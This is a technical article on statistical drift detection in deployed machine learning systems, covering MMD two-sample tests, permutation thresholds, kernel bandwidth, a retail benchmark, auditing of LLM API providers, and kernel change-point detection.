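# Detecting drift in deployed learning systems with MMD, kernel change-point, ADF and KPSS tests, and where each fails

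## What a drift monitor observes and what counts as a change

Drift detection is the statistical monitoring of a deployed machine learning system for changes in the data that reach it. *Drift* is a change over time in the distribution that generates the data. A model learns from past data, so its later accuracy depends on new data resembling the old. When customers change their habits, sensors age, or a supplier's database switches from euros to cents, the model still returns answers in the right format, but more of them are wrong. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) cite tracking drift as one reason to monitor AI systems in use. They also list drift detection among the field's unsolved problems.

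Four classical statistical tools are available for detecting drift. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) test compares two samples. Kernel change-point detection (KCP) divides a series into segments that are each homogeneous as measured by a kernel, a function that scores how similar two data points are. The augmented Dickey-Fuller (ADF) and Kwiatkowski-Phillips-Schmidt-Shin (KPSS) tests come from econometrics and are used to check whether a series wanders without returning or keeps to a stable level or trend. The tools need different inputs, so the choice depends first on what data the system's operator can see.

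### A fraud model with late labels

A model that scores card payments for fraud, for example, takes the features of a payment (amount, merchant, country, hour) as its input X and returns a prediction, which the payment network uses to accept or refuse the payment. The label Y records whether the payment was fraudulent. Sethi, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Proactive Detection of Model Degradation in Financial Fraud Prediction with Delayed Labels*, put the usual wait for that label at one to six months and call it a "blind period". Investigators shorten the wait only a little because, as Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues point out, they promptly check only a small set of transactions, while customers and fraudsters keep changing their behaviour.

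Labels take longer to arrive in lending. Solozobov (2026), in *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems*, gives a delay of 12 to 36 months for consumer credit, since a loan has to run before anyone knows whether the borrower repaid. Some labels never arrive. Cloudera Fast Forward Labs' *Inferring Concept Drift Without Labeled Data* (2021) gives the example of a bank that refuses a loan and so never learns whether the applicant would have defaulted.

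*Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) shows in a simulation how label delays slow drift detection. A classifier's precision (the share of its positive predictions that are correct) fell from 0.78 to below 0.70 as the data drifted. When labels arrived immediately, a detector that watched for a precision drop of more than 5% fired soon after the decline began. When labels arrived a week late, it fired several steps later, with each step covering about 1.7 days. With delays of months to years, which are realistic for mental-health outcomes, it did not fire before the simulation ended.

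In the meantime, the operator of the fraud model can log the inputs, the model's predictions, and summary metrics such as response time or the daily share of refused payments. Most monitoring uses these data. In *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production*, Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues (2026) reviewed 94 academic and practitioner sources and found that changes in inputs and in predictions were among the most frequently monitored properties. Only two sources covered monitoring of the relationship between inputs and outcomes.

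### Changes in P(X) and changes in P(Y given X)

The joint distribution of inputs and labels factors into two parts:

P(X, Y) = P(X) · P(Y | X)

The input distribution, P(X), and the probability of each label for a given input, P(Y | X), can each change without the other. A change in P(X) is called feature drift, data drift, covariate shift or virtual drift. A change in P(Y | X) is called concept drift or real drift. *From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (2025), a survey of model monitoring, adds prediction drift, a change in the distribution of the model's outputs.

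Two lines are enough to show what a monitor without labels can miss. Let X = 1 mark a payment from a new device and Y = 1 a fraud, with toy probabilities:

- Before: P(X = 1) = 0.5, P(Y = 1 | X = 1) = 0.9, P(Y = 1 | X = 0) = 0.1
- After: P(X = 1) = 0.5, P(Y = 1 | X = 1) = 0.1, P(Y = 1 | X = 0) = 0.9

A model that flags every payment from a new device is right 90% of the time before the change and 10% of the time after it, but P(X) stays the same. If the payments are independent, a sample of inputs of any size has the same joint distribution before and after the change, so any test computed from those inputs raises an alarm with the same probability in both cases. Monitoring the model's predictions doesn't help either, because the model computes them from X. The overall fraud rate also stays at one half, so tracking it would not reveal the change.

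Solozobov ran the same check on 1.37 million Lending Club loans covering 11 years. Altering the labels but not the features left all four label-free metrics exactly unchanged in every time window. This follows from the design, since none of the metrics takes a label as input, and Solozobov presents it as a structural verification. Altering the features raised the population stability index, which measures how far two histograms differ, by as much as 1.84; a common industry threshold for drift is 0.2.

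Monitoring without labels therefore assumes that P(X) and P(Y | X) often change together, as *Time to Retrain?* (2024) states. But P(X) can also change harmlessly, while P(Y | X) stays the same. In an example from Cloudera Fast Forward Labs, a clothing brand hires a new designer and the style of its catalogue changes, but a customer in the tropics still wants light clothes, so the old recommendations still hold. Solozobov cites a field case from Eck and colleagues, who ran Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests (which compare the distribution of one variable in two samples) on deployed supply-chain models. Every test was highly significant, but none of the differences mattered to operations. An alarm on X is a good reason to collect some labels early, though it is a poor estimate of how much accuracy the model has lost.

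### Drift in independent data

The definition of drift is settled for independent data. In *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift*, Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2023) let each data point come from a distribution D_t that may depend on the observation time t. Drift means that D_s ≠ D_t for some times s and t. They then refine this to require that D_S ≠ D_T with probability above zero when two observation times S and T are drawn at random from the times at which data arrive. The refinement excludes changes so brief that no sample would ever contain them. A data point may be an input alone or an input with its label, so the definition covers both factors of P(X, Y).

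Hinder, Artelt and Hammer (2019) proved in *A probability theoretic approach to drifting data in continuous time domains* that, for ordinary numerical data, drift is equivalent to statistical dependence between a data point and its timestamp. This formulation is often easier to work with. For example, a stream of payments drifts if knowing a payment's date improves a guess about its amount.

The change may be abrupt or slow. In incremental drift, the distribution itself moves smoothly from old to new. In gradual drift, points from the old and new distributions arrive mixed together, with the new ones becoming more common. Old distributions may also return, as they do with the seasons.

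An operator usually looks for drift by comparing a reference window, an older stretch of the stream, with a current window. This works because the observations are independent. If thousands of unrelated payments arrive each hour, the average of any bounded function of the payments in a window approaches its expected value under the distributions in force during that window. With enough payments, the operator can shorten the window and still estimate that value well.

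A logged metric, unlike a stream of individual records, is a single time series. The daily share of refused payments, for example, gives 365 values a year, and each may depend on the day before. Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2023), in *A Remark on Concept Drift for Dependent Data*, illustrate the difference by contrasting temperature, which has one value at each moment, with a stream of ballots, where the distribution of votes matters more than any single vote. Sampling the temperature more often adds detail to the same curve but does not produce a second curve from the same process. The average over a window therefore describes the recorded path and may differ from the expected value of the process. Researchers disagree about what should count as drift in a single dependent series like this.

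### Three meanings of "stationary"

Time-series analysts describe the absence of change with the word *stationary*, which has at least three meanings. X_t denotes the random value at time t.

- **Strict stationarity:** for any times t₁, …, tₙ and any displacement s, the values (X_{t₁}, …, X_{tₙ}) have the same joint distribution as (X_{t₁+s}, …, X_{tₙ+s}).
- **Wide-sense stationarity** (also called weak): the mean is the same at all times, the variance is finite, and the covariance of X_t and X_{t+h} depends only on the gap h.
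- **Single-time stationarity:** X_t has the same distribution for every t, with no condition on how values at different times relate.

Strict stationarity implies the single-time version, and also the wide-sense version if the variance is finite. Neither of these two versions implies the other or strict stationarity. Suppose every value of a series is standard normal, but neighbouring values are independent in the first year and have a correlation of 0.9 in the second. This series is stationary at single times but not in the wide or strict sense. Suppose instead that the values are independent and alternate between a standard normal draw and a fair coin flip between −1 and 1. The mean is always 0, the variance is always 1 and the covariances between different times are 0, so the series is wide-sense stationary even though its distribution changes at every step.

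Papers do not always use separate terms for the two. Hinder, Artelt and Hammer use "drift" for the strict version, while the later paper on dependent data uses it for the single-time version.

### The vocabulary of testing

A test starts from a *null hypothesis*, a default claim about the data, such as "both windows come from the same distribution". The *p-value* is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the one obtained if the null hypothesis is true. The operator rejects the null hypothesis when the p-value falls below a level chosen beforehand, often 0.05.

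A *false alarm* is an alarm raised when there is no drift. *Power* is the probability that a test rejects its null hypothesis when that hypothesis is false. *Detection delay* is the time between a change and the alarm that follows it. Researchers use *ROC-AUC* to compare methods without fixing a threshold. It is the probability that a score ranks a random drifting series above a random non-drifting one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.

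### Four changes to one sine wave

Let the logged metric be hourly payment volume, scaled so that it follows a daily cycle plus noise:

X_t = f(t) + ε_t, with f(t) = sin(2πt / 24)

Here t is the number of hours since noon on the first day, so volume peaks at six each evening. Something happens at t = 240, ten days in.

- **Jump:** the signal becomes f(t) + a for t ≥ 240. With a = 0.5, every hour of the day runs half a unit higher.
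- **Linear trend:** the signal is f(t) + bt throughout. With b = 0.002, it gains 0.48 over the first ten days, and no single moment marks a change.
- **Time shift:** the signal becomes f(t + d) for t ≥ 240. With d = 6, the peak moves from six in the evening to noon. Shape, height and speed stay as they were, and over any whole day the signal takes the same values as before, at different hours.
- **Slowdown:** the signal becomes f(ct) for t ≥ 240, with c at least 0 and below 1. With c = 0.5, a cycle lasts 48 hours. With c = 0, the signal freezes at f(0) = 0 and only noise remains.

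Hinder and colleagues tested drift detectors on artificial series built from these ingredients. They counted the jump, the time shift and the slowdown as drift but treated the linear trend as part of the expected pattern, so a method that reacted to the trend was scored as making a mistake. An operator whose share of refused payments rises by a tenth of a percentage point every week might want that reaction. If a method raised an alarm on every trending series and on nothing else, this test would score all of its alarms as false, even if the operator wanted every one of them.

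The right convention depends on what the operator wants to know, so it can't be determined from the data alone. *Multi-site modelling and reconstruction of past extreme skew surges* (2025), a study of storm surges on the French Atlantic coast, treats trends over time as an expected pattern. After initial tests cast some doubt on stationarity, the researchers removed the trends and tested again. That is reasonable for modelling surges around a trend, but an engineer checking whether surges were growing would have needed the trend. The operator has to make the same decision about the daily cycle in the sine example.

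### Reading the four tools

An operator also has to know which test result signals drift. The null hypothesis of the MMD test is that nothing differs, so a small p-value signals drift. A small p-value is also the warning in the KPSS test. *Universal Patterns in the Blockchain* (2025), an analysis of cryptocurrency networks, takes a KPSS p-value below 0.05 to indicate a non-stationary series. KCP in its basic form estimates where changes occur and has no null hypothesis to reject.

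ADF has the reverse null hypothesis, that the series has a *unit root*, meaning that shocks have permanent effects, as in a random walk. Rejection is therefore reassuring. *Early-Warning Signals of Political Risk in Stablecoin Markets* (2025) follows the common practice of treating a series as stationary if the test rejects and as non-stationary otherwise. Concluding that a series is non-stationary is less justified, since the test can also fail to reject because the series is short or noisy.

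The reversal changes what the 0.05 level controls. With MMD or KPSS, it limits false alarms to about one in twenty if the test's assumptions hold. With ADF, it limits the chance of passing a series as stationary when it has a unit root. ADF's false-alarm rate on stationary series is one minus the test's power, which the operator does not set by choosing 0.05.

| Tool | Input | Null hypothesis | Result an operator would read as an alarm |
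|---|---|---|---|
| MMD test | Two samples, such as a reference window and a current window | Both samples come from the same distribution | Small p-value |
| KCP | One series in time order | None in the basic form; "no change" corresponds to a single segment | One or more estimated change points |
| ADF test | One series in time order | The series has a unit root | Large p-value: failure to reject suggests non-stationarity |
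| KPSS test | One series in time order | The series is stationary around a level or a linear trend | Small p-value |

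## Maximum mean discrepancy as a test of whether two samples differ

The MMD test estimates the distance between the distributions that produced a reference window and a current window of data. This suits drift detection because a stream has drift exactly when some two time windows have different distributions. Hinder and colleagues list this as one of several equivalent definitions of drift. The standard form of the test, from *A Kernel Two-Sample Test* (Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues, 2012), requires independent observations but assumes nothing about the shape of either distribution.

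### From a kernel to a distance

Comparing the average payment in two windows would reveal a change in the mean but miss a change in the spread. Comparing the average squared payment as well would reveal a change in the spread but still miss subtler changes. A kernel allows a very large set of averages to be compared at once. Every positive definite kernel k has a feature map φ, a function that turns a data point into a vector, such that k(x, y) is the inner product of φ(x) and φ(y). For the Gaussian kernel this vector has infinitely many coordinates, but they never have to be computed because the calculation needs only the values of k.

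The *mean embedding* of a distribution P is its average feature vector, μ_P = E[φ(X)], with X drawn from P. MMD is the distance between two mean embeddings:

MMD(P, Q) = ‖μ_P − μ_Q‖

Squaring this and multiplying out the inner products gives

MMD²(P, Q) = E[k(X, X′)] + E[k(Y, Y′)] − 2 E[k(X, Y)]

Here X and X′ are independent draws from P, and Y and Y′ are independent draws from Q. The formula adds the average similarity within each distribution and subtracts twice the average similarity between them. If P = Q, all three averages are equal and MMD is zero.

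The word "maximum" comes from an equivalent definition. MMD is the largest gap between E[f(X)] and E[f(Y)] over all functions f in the kernel's function space with norm at most 1. The function that attains it, called the witness function, is proportional to E[k(X, t)] − E[k(Y, t)]. It is high around values t that are more common under P and low around values more common under Q, so an operator can plot it to see where two windows differ.

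With samples x₁, …, x_m and y₁, …, y_n, sample averages take the place of the expectations:

MMD²_b = (1/m²) Σ k(xᵢ, xⱼ) + (1/n²) Σ k(yᵢ, yⱼ) − (2/mn) Σ k(xᵢ, yⱼ)

Each sum runs over all pairs i and j. The subscript b stands for "biased". The first two sums compare every point with itself, which raises the estimate. The unbiased version leaves out these self-comparisons and divides by m(m − 1) and n(n − 1) instead. It can be slightly negative.

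### A calculation by hand

Let the kernel be k(x, y) = exp(−(x − y)²/2), the reference sample {0, 1} and the current sample {2, 3}. The kernel value is 1 for two equal points, 0.607 at distance 1, 0.135 at distance 2 and 0.011 at distance 3.

- Within the reference sample: (1 + 0.607 + 0.607 + 1) / 4 = 0.803
- Within the current sample, which has the same spacing: 0.803
- Between the samples: (0.135 + 0.011 + 0.607 + 0.135) / 4 = 0.222

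So MMD²_b = 0.803 + 0.803 − 2 × 0.222 ≈ 1.16. The unbiased version gives 0.607 + 0.607 − 0.444 ≈ 0.77.

Reversing both samples, to {1, 0} and {3, 2}, leaves the result at 1.16 because each sum contains the same pairs in a different order. Reordering samples of any size also leaves the result unchanged. If a metric climbs through 0, 1, 2, 3 in the reference window and falls through 3, 2, 1, 0 in the current one, MMD²_b is exactly zero. The test ignores order in time within a window, unless each data point includes some of that order, for example as a pair of consecutive values. It can therefore miss a time shift in a daily cycle when both windows cover whole days.

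### Setting the threshold by permutation

The value 1.16 has no meaning by itself. Multiplying the kernel by a constant c multiplies MMD² by c, as *Bellman Contraction under MMD* (2026) points out, so a larger value may reflect only a change of units. The operator needs to know what values to expect when nothing has changed. A permutation test finds out from the data:

1. Compute the statistic T for the two windows as they stand.
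2. Pool all m + n points.
3. Shuffle the pool, call the first m points "reference" and the rest "current", and compute the statistic again.
4. Repeat this B times, for instance 1,000.
5. Set the p-value to (1 + the number of shuffled statistics at least as large as T) / (B + 1).

If both windows come from the same distribution and the points are independent, the pooled data are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them does not change their joint distribution. The real split is then one random split among many, so a p-value below 0.05 occurs at most 5% of the time. This limit is no longer guaranteed when the points are serially dependent.

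Splitting the four points into {0, 2} and {1, 3} gives 0.22, and {0, 3} and {1, 2} gives 0.57. The real split, {0, 1} and {2, 3}, gives 1.16, as does the same split with the labels swapped. Two of the six labelled splits therefore reach the observed value, so the p-value is 1/3. It would still be 1/3 if the second sample were {1000, 1001}. With equal windows, a result can be significant at 0.05 only if each window has at least four points.

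Gretton and colleagues also derived thresholds from worst-case bounds. These hold for every distribution and need no resampling, but they give the test low power. For a kernel with values between 0 and 1, the threshold for MMD_b at the 0.05 level is about 3.45 × √(2/m), with m points in each sample. MMD_b cannot exceed √2, so the test can never reject with fewer than 12 points per sample. On one set of brain recordings, with samples of 1,000, the bound-based test failed to detect a real difference 99.7% of the time, compared with 3.3% when the threshold came from resampling the pooled data.

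Some monitoring tools use fixed cut-offs instead. In *Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems*, Ba (2026) criticises the customary cut-offs of 0.10 and 0.25 for the population stability index because their error rates depend on the number of categories and the sample sizes.

### Characteristic kernels and the promise to detect any difference

The kernel determines which differences MMD can detect. With k(x, y) = xy, MMD² reduces to (E[X] − E[Y])², so two distributions with the same mean have an MMD of zero even if their variances differ. A polynomial kernel of degree two detects differences in mean and variance but not in kurtosis, a measure of how heavy the tails are.

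A kernel is *characteristic* if different distributions always have different mean embeddings, so that MMD is zero only when P = Q. The Gaussian and Laplace kernels have this property for ordinary numerical data, which is why MMD is described as a test that detects any difference. With a characteristic kernel, the test's power against any fixed difference approaches 1 as the samples grow. But at any given sample size, the test has little power to detect some differences.

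Gretton and colleagues prove this for every two-sample test with a construction. Suppose a faulty payment system replays records at random from a fixed file of one million genuine old payments. The distribution has changed, since only those million payments are now possible. But a sample of 1,000 records has no repeats about 61% of the time, and then looks exactly like 1,000 fresh payments, so no test on 1,000 records can reliably catch the fault.

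### Sample size and the share of data affected

A normal distribution shows how quickly power fades. Let the reference distribution be standard normal, let the current one have mean δ and the same variance, and use the kernel from the hand calculation. Then

MMD² = (2/√3) · (1 − exp(−δ²/6))

A shift of δ = 0.5 gives an MMD² of 0.047, and a shift of 0.1 gives 0.0019. When nothing has changed, the biased estimate averages about 0.85/n with n points in each window, and its random spread also shrinks in proportion to 1/n. At n = 100 this average is 0.0085, so the larger shift can be distinguished from noise but the smaller one can't. For small shifts, MMD² is roughly proportional to δ², so a shift one fifth as large takes about 25 times as much data to detect.

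The share of affected points matters in the same way. Suppose a fraction ε of the current points come from a new distribution R and the rest still come from P. The mean embedding of the mixture is (1 − ε)μ_P + εμ_R, so

MMD²(P, Q) = ε² · MMD²(P, R)

If a supplier's error corrupts 10% of payments, the squared distance is 1% of what it would be if the error corrupted all of them.

### Choosing the bandwidth

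The Gaussian kernel exp(−(x − y)²/2σ²) has an adjustable width σ, called the *bandwidth*. The hand calculation used σ = 1. If σ is close to zero, only identical points count as similar, so every split of the four example points gives the same statistic and the p-value is 1.

If σ is very large, the kernel is approximately 1 − (x − y)²/2σ², and MMD² is approximately the squared difference in means divided by σ². MMD² becomes tiny, but the permuted values shrink with it, so the test loses power against every change except a change in the mean. A large σ can therefore help when only the mean has changed. In an experiment with a pure location shift, *Kernel Two-Sample Testing via Directional Components Analysis* (2025) reports that widening the bandwidth to 100 raised a kernel test's power to 96.6%.

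Gretton and colleagues compromise between the extremes by setting σ to the median distance between points in the pooled sample. They call this a heuristic, and it can perform badly. *Are Two Datasets Close Enough With Statistical Significance?* (2025) measured the power of MMD on two-dimensional normal data with 150 points per sample. The test was whether two distributions differed by more than a tolerance, which is harder to tell than whether they differ at all. Power was 0.33 at the median bandwidth, 0.90 at 0.3 times the median and 0.04 at twice the median. The distance between means was the same in the pair of distributions that set the tolerance and the pair to detect. The pairs differed only in variance, so a wide kernel, which is mostly sensitive to differences in means, would be expected to fail here.

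The best bandwidth depends on how fine-grained the difference is, which the operator does not know in advance. *Gaussian Approximation for High-Dimensional Weighted and Two-Sample U-statistics with Size-Dependent Kernels* (2025) describes Li and Yuan's remedy, which is to compute a normalised statistic for each of a range of bandwidths and use the largest. This loses little power compared with a test that uses the right bandwidth. The software in *Power Studies For Two-Sample and Goodness-of-Fit Methods For Multivariate Data* (2026) similarly combines MMD results from ten bandwidths.

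Another option is to choose the kernel that should give the most power. *Maximum Mean Discrepancy with Unequal Sample Sizes via Generalized U-Statistics* (2025) does this by maximising the estimated MMD² divided by its standard deviation, and extends the method to windows of different sizes, such as a year of reference data and a day of current data. The operator should choose the kernel on separate data or repeat the choice inside every permutation. Otherwise the kernel fits chance differences between the two windows, and false alarms increase. The median heuristic avoids this problem because shuffling the pooled points leaves their median distance unchanged.

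Whether a fixed kernel is good enough depends on how the difference between the two distributions changes as the sample grows. Gretton and colleagues cite a result that if the difference gets smaller but keeps the same shape, a fixed bandwidth detects smaller differences than a shrinking one. But if the difference may also become finer, a fixed kernel is suboptimal, because it gives very little weight to fine detail. *Regularization vs. Convolution in Kernel-Based Hypothesis Testing* (2026) compares two remedies: shrinking the bandwidth as more data arrive, and keeping the kernel but amplifying the components to which it gives little weight. Wan, Liang and Yoon (2024), in *Online Drift Detection with Maximum Concept Discrepancy*, replace the fixed kernel with a neural network that keeps training on the stream.

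### Dimension

Adding features can make an MMD test more or less powerful. Gretton and colleagues compared samples of 250 points from normal distributions in up to 2,500 dimensions. When the distributions differed in variance, one version of the test became more powerful as the dimension rose, because the variance differed in every coordinate and each extra coordinate added evidence.

When only one coordinate changes, adding hundreds of irrelevant columns is likely to weaken an MMD test. The squared distance between two standard normal points in d dimensions has mean 2d and standard deviation √(8d). Shifting one coordinate by 1 adds only 1 to the average squared distance between the samples, while the standard deviation grows from 2.8 in one dimension to 141 in 2,500.

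In image data, detection depends on the type of change. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser and colleagues, 2019) is a benchmark that applies known alterations to two image datasets, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs). *Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (Pullu, Arslan and colleagues, 2026) reproduced its results with mean absolute errors of 0.030 to 0.053 in detection accuracy. The 2026 paper compared MMD with feature-wise Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) tests, which test each pixel separately at a significance level made stricter to account for the number of pixels.

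With 1,000 images, MMD detected 60% of the cases on MNIST in which some classes were missing, and 27% on CIFAR-10. The KS tests detected at most 27% and 13%, respectively. On CIFAR-10 images with adversarial changes, which aim to fool a classifier while barely altering the pixels, MMD detected 7% of cases and KS none. But KS was better at detecting Gaussian noise. With noise in every image, its median p-value fell below 0.05 from 50 images onwards, whereas MMD needed 1,000. With noise in only 10% of images, KS needed 10,000, and MMD's median p-value was still near 0.4 at 1,000, the largest sample on which the researchers ran it. This is expected, because MMD² falls by a factor of 100 when the affected share falls from 100% to 10%.

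### The Trendyol study

Computing every kernel value takes time proportional to the square of the sample size, which is impractical for millions of rows. *Random Fourier features* reduce this to time proportional to the number of rows. For a Gaussian kernel, the method draws D random directions w and offsets b once, then turns each data point x into a vector of D numbers of the form cos(w·x + b). With suitable scaling, the inner product of two such vectors approximates k(x, y). The average of a window's vectors then serves as its mean embedding, and the squared distance between two windows' averages approximates MMD².

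Pullu and colleagues tested this version of MMD at Trendyol, a Turkish online retailer, on a table of 137.5 million rows that feeds the company's live recommendation system. They divided the table into 50 buckets of about 2.75 million rows and compared each with a fixed reference of 100,000 rows, using D = 200.

The table had no outcome column, so the researchers constructed one. Before the drift, the label was 1 if a product collection had any visual similarity to the item it was built around, which was true of 22% of rows. During the drift, labels moved towards a second rule based on textual similarity, under which 45% of rows would be labelled 1. The researchers left every feature unchanged. The test compared 11-dimensional vectors that included the synthetic label.

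They injected four types of drift, starting about 60% of the way through: a sudden switch, a gradual S-shaped transition, a linear ("incremental") transition, and a recurring drift that switched on and off. The strong setting applied the change to 60% of rows with a severity of 0.75, and the weak setting applied it to 10% with a severity of 0.25. Averaged over a scenario, the strong drifts flipped 5.2% to 10.3% of labels and the weak ones 0.29% to 0.57%.

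In the strong setting, averaged over the four types, random-feature MMD had a correlation of 0.940 with the expected size of the drift. It raised an alarm in 80.4% of the buckets with drift and 3.2% of those without drift. In the weak setting, it detected no drift.

| Injected drift | Correlation, strong | True positives, strong | False positives, strong | Correlation, weak | True positives, weak |
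|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden | 0.948 | 95.2% | 3.4% | −0.094 | 0% |
| Gradual | 0.944 | 71.4% | 3.4% | −0.081 | 0% |
| Incremental | 0.942 | 71.4% | 3.4% | −0.083 | 0% |
| Recurring | 0.926 | 83.3% | 2.6% | −0.084 | 0% |

The ε² rule explains much of the gap. At full strength, the strong drift replaces a share 0.60 × 0.75 = 0.45 of the old joint distribution with the new one, and the weak drift replaces 0.10 × 0.25 = 0.025. The weak drift's share is 18 times smaller, so its squared distance is 18² = 324 times smaller. The researchers tested no settings between these two, so the point at which detection becomes reliable is unknown.

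The false-positive rate corresponds to one alarm among 29 unaffected buckets, or one among 38 for recurring drift. In all eight scenarios the statistic spiked at position 25 to about 20 times its usual level, which would account for that alarm. Collections there were 19% larger on average and similarity scores were 11% to 13% lower, so MMD had correctly detected a real difference, which counts as a false positive only because it was not injected.

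The researchers set the alarm threshold from the 29 unaffected buckets of one scenario instead of running a permutation test. They therefore measured false positives partly on the same data they used to set the threshold. They ran each scenario only once, and the 95% interval for the sudden-drift detection rate is 77% to 99%.

Feature-wise KS tests raised an alarm in every bucket, drifted or not, and their statistic had a correlation of −0.085 with the drift. Two identifier columns, one with about 5.9 million distinct values, differed between the reference and every bucket by a KS distance of about 0.20, while the drifting label contributed only about 0.06. The identifier columns may have differed because they had so many distinct values, or because the researchers took the first rows of each table instead of a random sample. The researchers did not separate the two explanations.

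Exact MMD also failed, raising false alarms in 98.4% of unaffected buckets. Pullu and colleagues suspect that small differences in bandwidth between buckets caused these alarms, but they did not confirm this. Exact MMD ran on samples of 3,000 rows and took 36 seconds per bucket, compared with 2.7 seconds for the random-feature version. Since both versions estimate the same distance, the random-feature version succeeded largely because of its larger samples and tuned threshold.

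The benchmark's most important limit is that its label is synthetic. The result shows that MMD can detect a change in the relationship between inputs and labels when the data include the labels, but recent payments in the fraud example don't have labels yet. The researchers also ordered the rows by a hash of their identifiers instead of by time, so the benchmark contained no daily cycles or dependence between neighbouring days.

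### Checking which language model a service provides

Companies that offer access to a language model can change it without telling their customers. They may quantize it (store its weights at lower precision to save money), watermark its output or train it further. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) treats detecting such changes as a two-sample problem. The customer sends the same prompts to the service and to a trusted reference, such as the published weights or the same service at an earlier date, and tests whether the answers have the same distribution. MMD fits this task well because the customer can draw independent samples on demand and their order carries no information.

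Gao and colleagues use a kernel that counts the positions at which two answers to the same prompt have the same token (a word or part of a word). Up to a constant, MMD² for one prompt is the sum, over positions and tokens, of the squared difference between the two models' probabilities of that token at that position. The kernel is not characteristic, so MMD can be zero even when the two distributions differ. For example, one model might answer "yes yes" or "no no" with equal probability, and another "yes no" or "no yes". Both models then give "yes" and "no" equal probability at each position, so MMD is zero. Gao and colleagues accept this weakness because the more general kernels they tried had less power in small samples. A kernel that counts only identical answers, for instance, may have none to count among a few hundred long texts.

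The test had a median power of 77.4% against quantization and watermarking in simulations with 25 Wikipedia prompts, answers of 50 tokens and an average of 10 answers per prompt. It was much weaker against fp16, a mild reduction in precision. It detected further training more than half of the time after 42 optimisation steps. Comparing answers character by character, which is necessary for models with different token vocabularies, raised the dimension and lowered power against quantization and watermarking. The test still distinguished different models 100% of the time, except within Meta's Llama family, where it distinguished the closest pairs about 75% of the time.

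Gao and colleagues then audited 31 services from nine providers, each offering one of four Llama models, in the summer of 2024. They flagged a service only if its output differed from that of both the full-precision and the fp16 versions of Meta's weights, and 11 of the 31 met that criterion. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Perplexity's version of Llama-3 8B was about as far from the original as GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different company's model. Liang, a co-author, is a co-founder of Together AI, one of the providers that passed every test. Gao and colleagues disclose this and say that no provider saw the work before publication.

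A failed test shows that the output differs, but not whether it is worse. On a set of programming tasks, differences in MMD explained about 39% of the variation in accuracy differences (R² = 0.392). Some pairs of services had similar accuracy but a large MMD because they gave different wrong answers.

Later work found the method less dependable. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) applied it to services that mix answers from the original model and a substitute. When smaller models were replaced by quantized versions, power stayed below 0.2 and was usually close to 0.05, the rate expected from false alarms alone. The study also found large distances between copies of the same model running on different inference software, and concluded that the test cannot be fully trusted. Those distances may reflect real differences in output, in which case the test is right to detect them, but a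 customer checking whether the provider swapped the model cannot use MMD to distinguish a swap from a change in software.

Newer methods are meant to detect smaller changes at lower cost. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) uses the probabilities that some services return with each token, which carry more information than the token alone. It reports detecting a single step of further training at a fraction of the cost of other methods. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) proposes a low-cost test for relays, which pass requests on to a model provider. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) also aims to reduce cost, but it changes the null hypothesis from "the outputs have the same distribution" to "the model has the same parameters". Under that hypothesis, an alarm caused by new hardware or software is a false alarm.

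## Kernel change-point detection

An MMD test compares two windows that the operator has chosen. If the share of refused payments changed on one or more unknown days last spring, the operator would have to guess where to divide the windows. Kernel change-point detection (KCP) estimates how many times the distribution changed, and when. It works offline, on the complete series, whereas online detectors process each value as it arrives.

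### The cost of a segment

KCP needs a measure of how much the points in a stretch of data differ from one another. For a segment from time s to time e, containing L = e − s + 1 points, the cost is

C(s, e) = Σ k(xᵢ, xᵢ) − (1/L) Σ k(xᵢ, xⱼ)

The first sum runs over the points of the segment and the second over all ordered pairs, including each point with itself. The result equals the sum of squared distances between the feature vectors φ(xᵢ) and their average. With the linear kernel k(x, y) = xy, this is the sum of squared deviations from the segment's mean, so KCP detects only changes in the mean. With a characteristic kernel, KCP can in principle detect any change in the distribution.

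Splitting a segment into parts of n₁ and n₂ points lowers the total cost by

n₁n₂/(n₁ + n₂) · MMD²_b

where MMD²_b is the biased estimate between the two parts. Each possible boundary therefore amounts to a two-sample comparison, weighted by the amount of data on either side. In a series of 1,000 points, a boundary in the middle has a weight of 250, but one that cuts off the last five points has a weight of about 5. A brief disturbance has to be much more extreme than a lasting one to produce the same saving.

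Because splitting never raises the cost, minimising the cost alone would put every point in its own segment. KCP therefore adds a penalty b for each segment and minimises

Σ C(segment) + b · (number of segments)

For the series 0, 1, 2, 3 and a Gaussian kernel of bandwidth 1, the best division into two segments is {0, 1} and {2, 3}. It reduces the total within-segment scatter by 1.16, which is the MMD²_b between the two segments multiplied by 2 · 2/4 = 1.

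| Segments | Lowest cost | Cost plus a penalty of 0.5 per segment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.95 | 2.45 |
| 2 | 0.79 | 1.79 |
| 3 | 0.39 | 1.89 |
| 4 | 0 | 2.00 |

Two segments give the lowest total for any penalty between 0.39 and 1.16. A larger penalty gives one segment, and a smaller one gives four. The number of changes KCP reports therefore depends on b as well as the data.

### Searching every segmentation

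There are about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to divide 1,000 points into 11 segments, but a dynamic programme finds the best one without listing them. Let I_D(t) be the lowest cost of dividing the first t points into D segments. Then I₁(t) = C(1, t), and for larger D

I_D(t) = min over s < t of [ I_{D−1}(s) + C(s + 1, t) ]

Here s is the end of the second-to-last segment. Wherever the last segment begins, the points before it must be divided optimally, and the programme has already computed the minimum for them. It stores the best s for each D and t, then traces the boundaries back from the end of the series. For 1,000 points and 11 segments, this takes about five million comparisons and gives the exact minimum.

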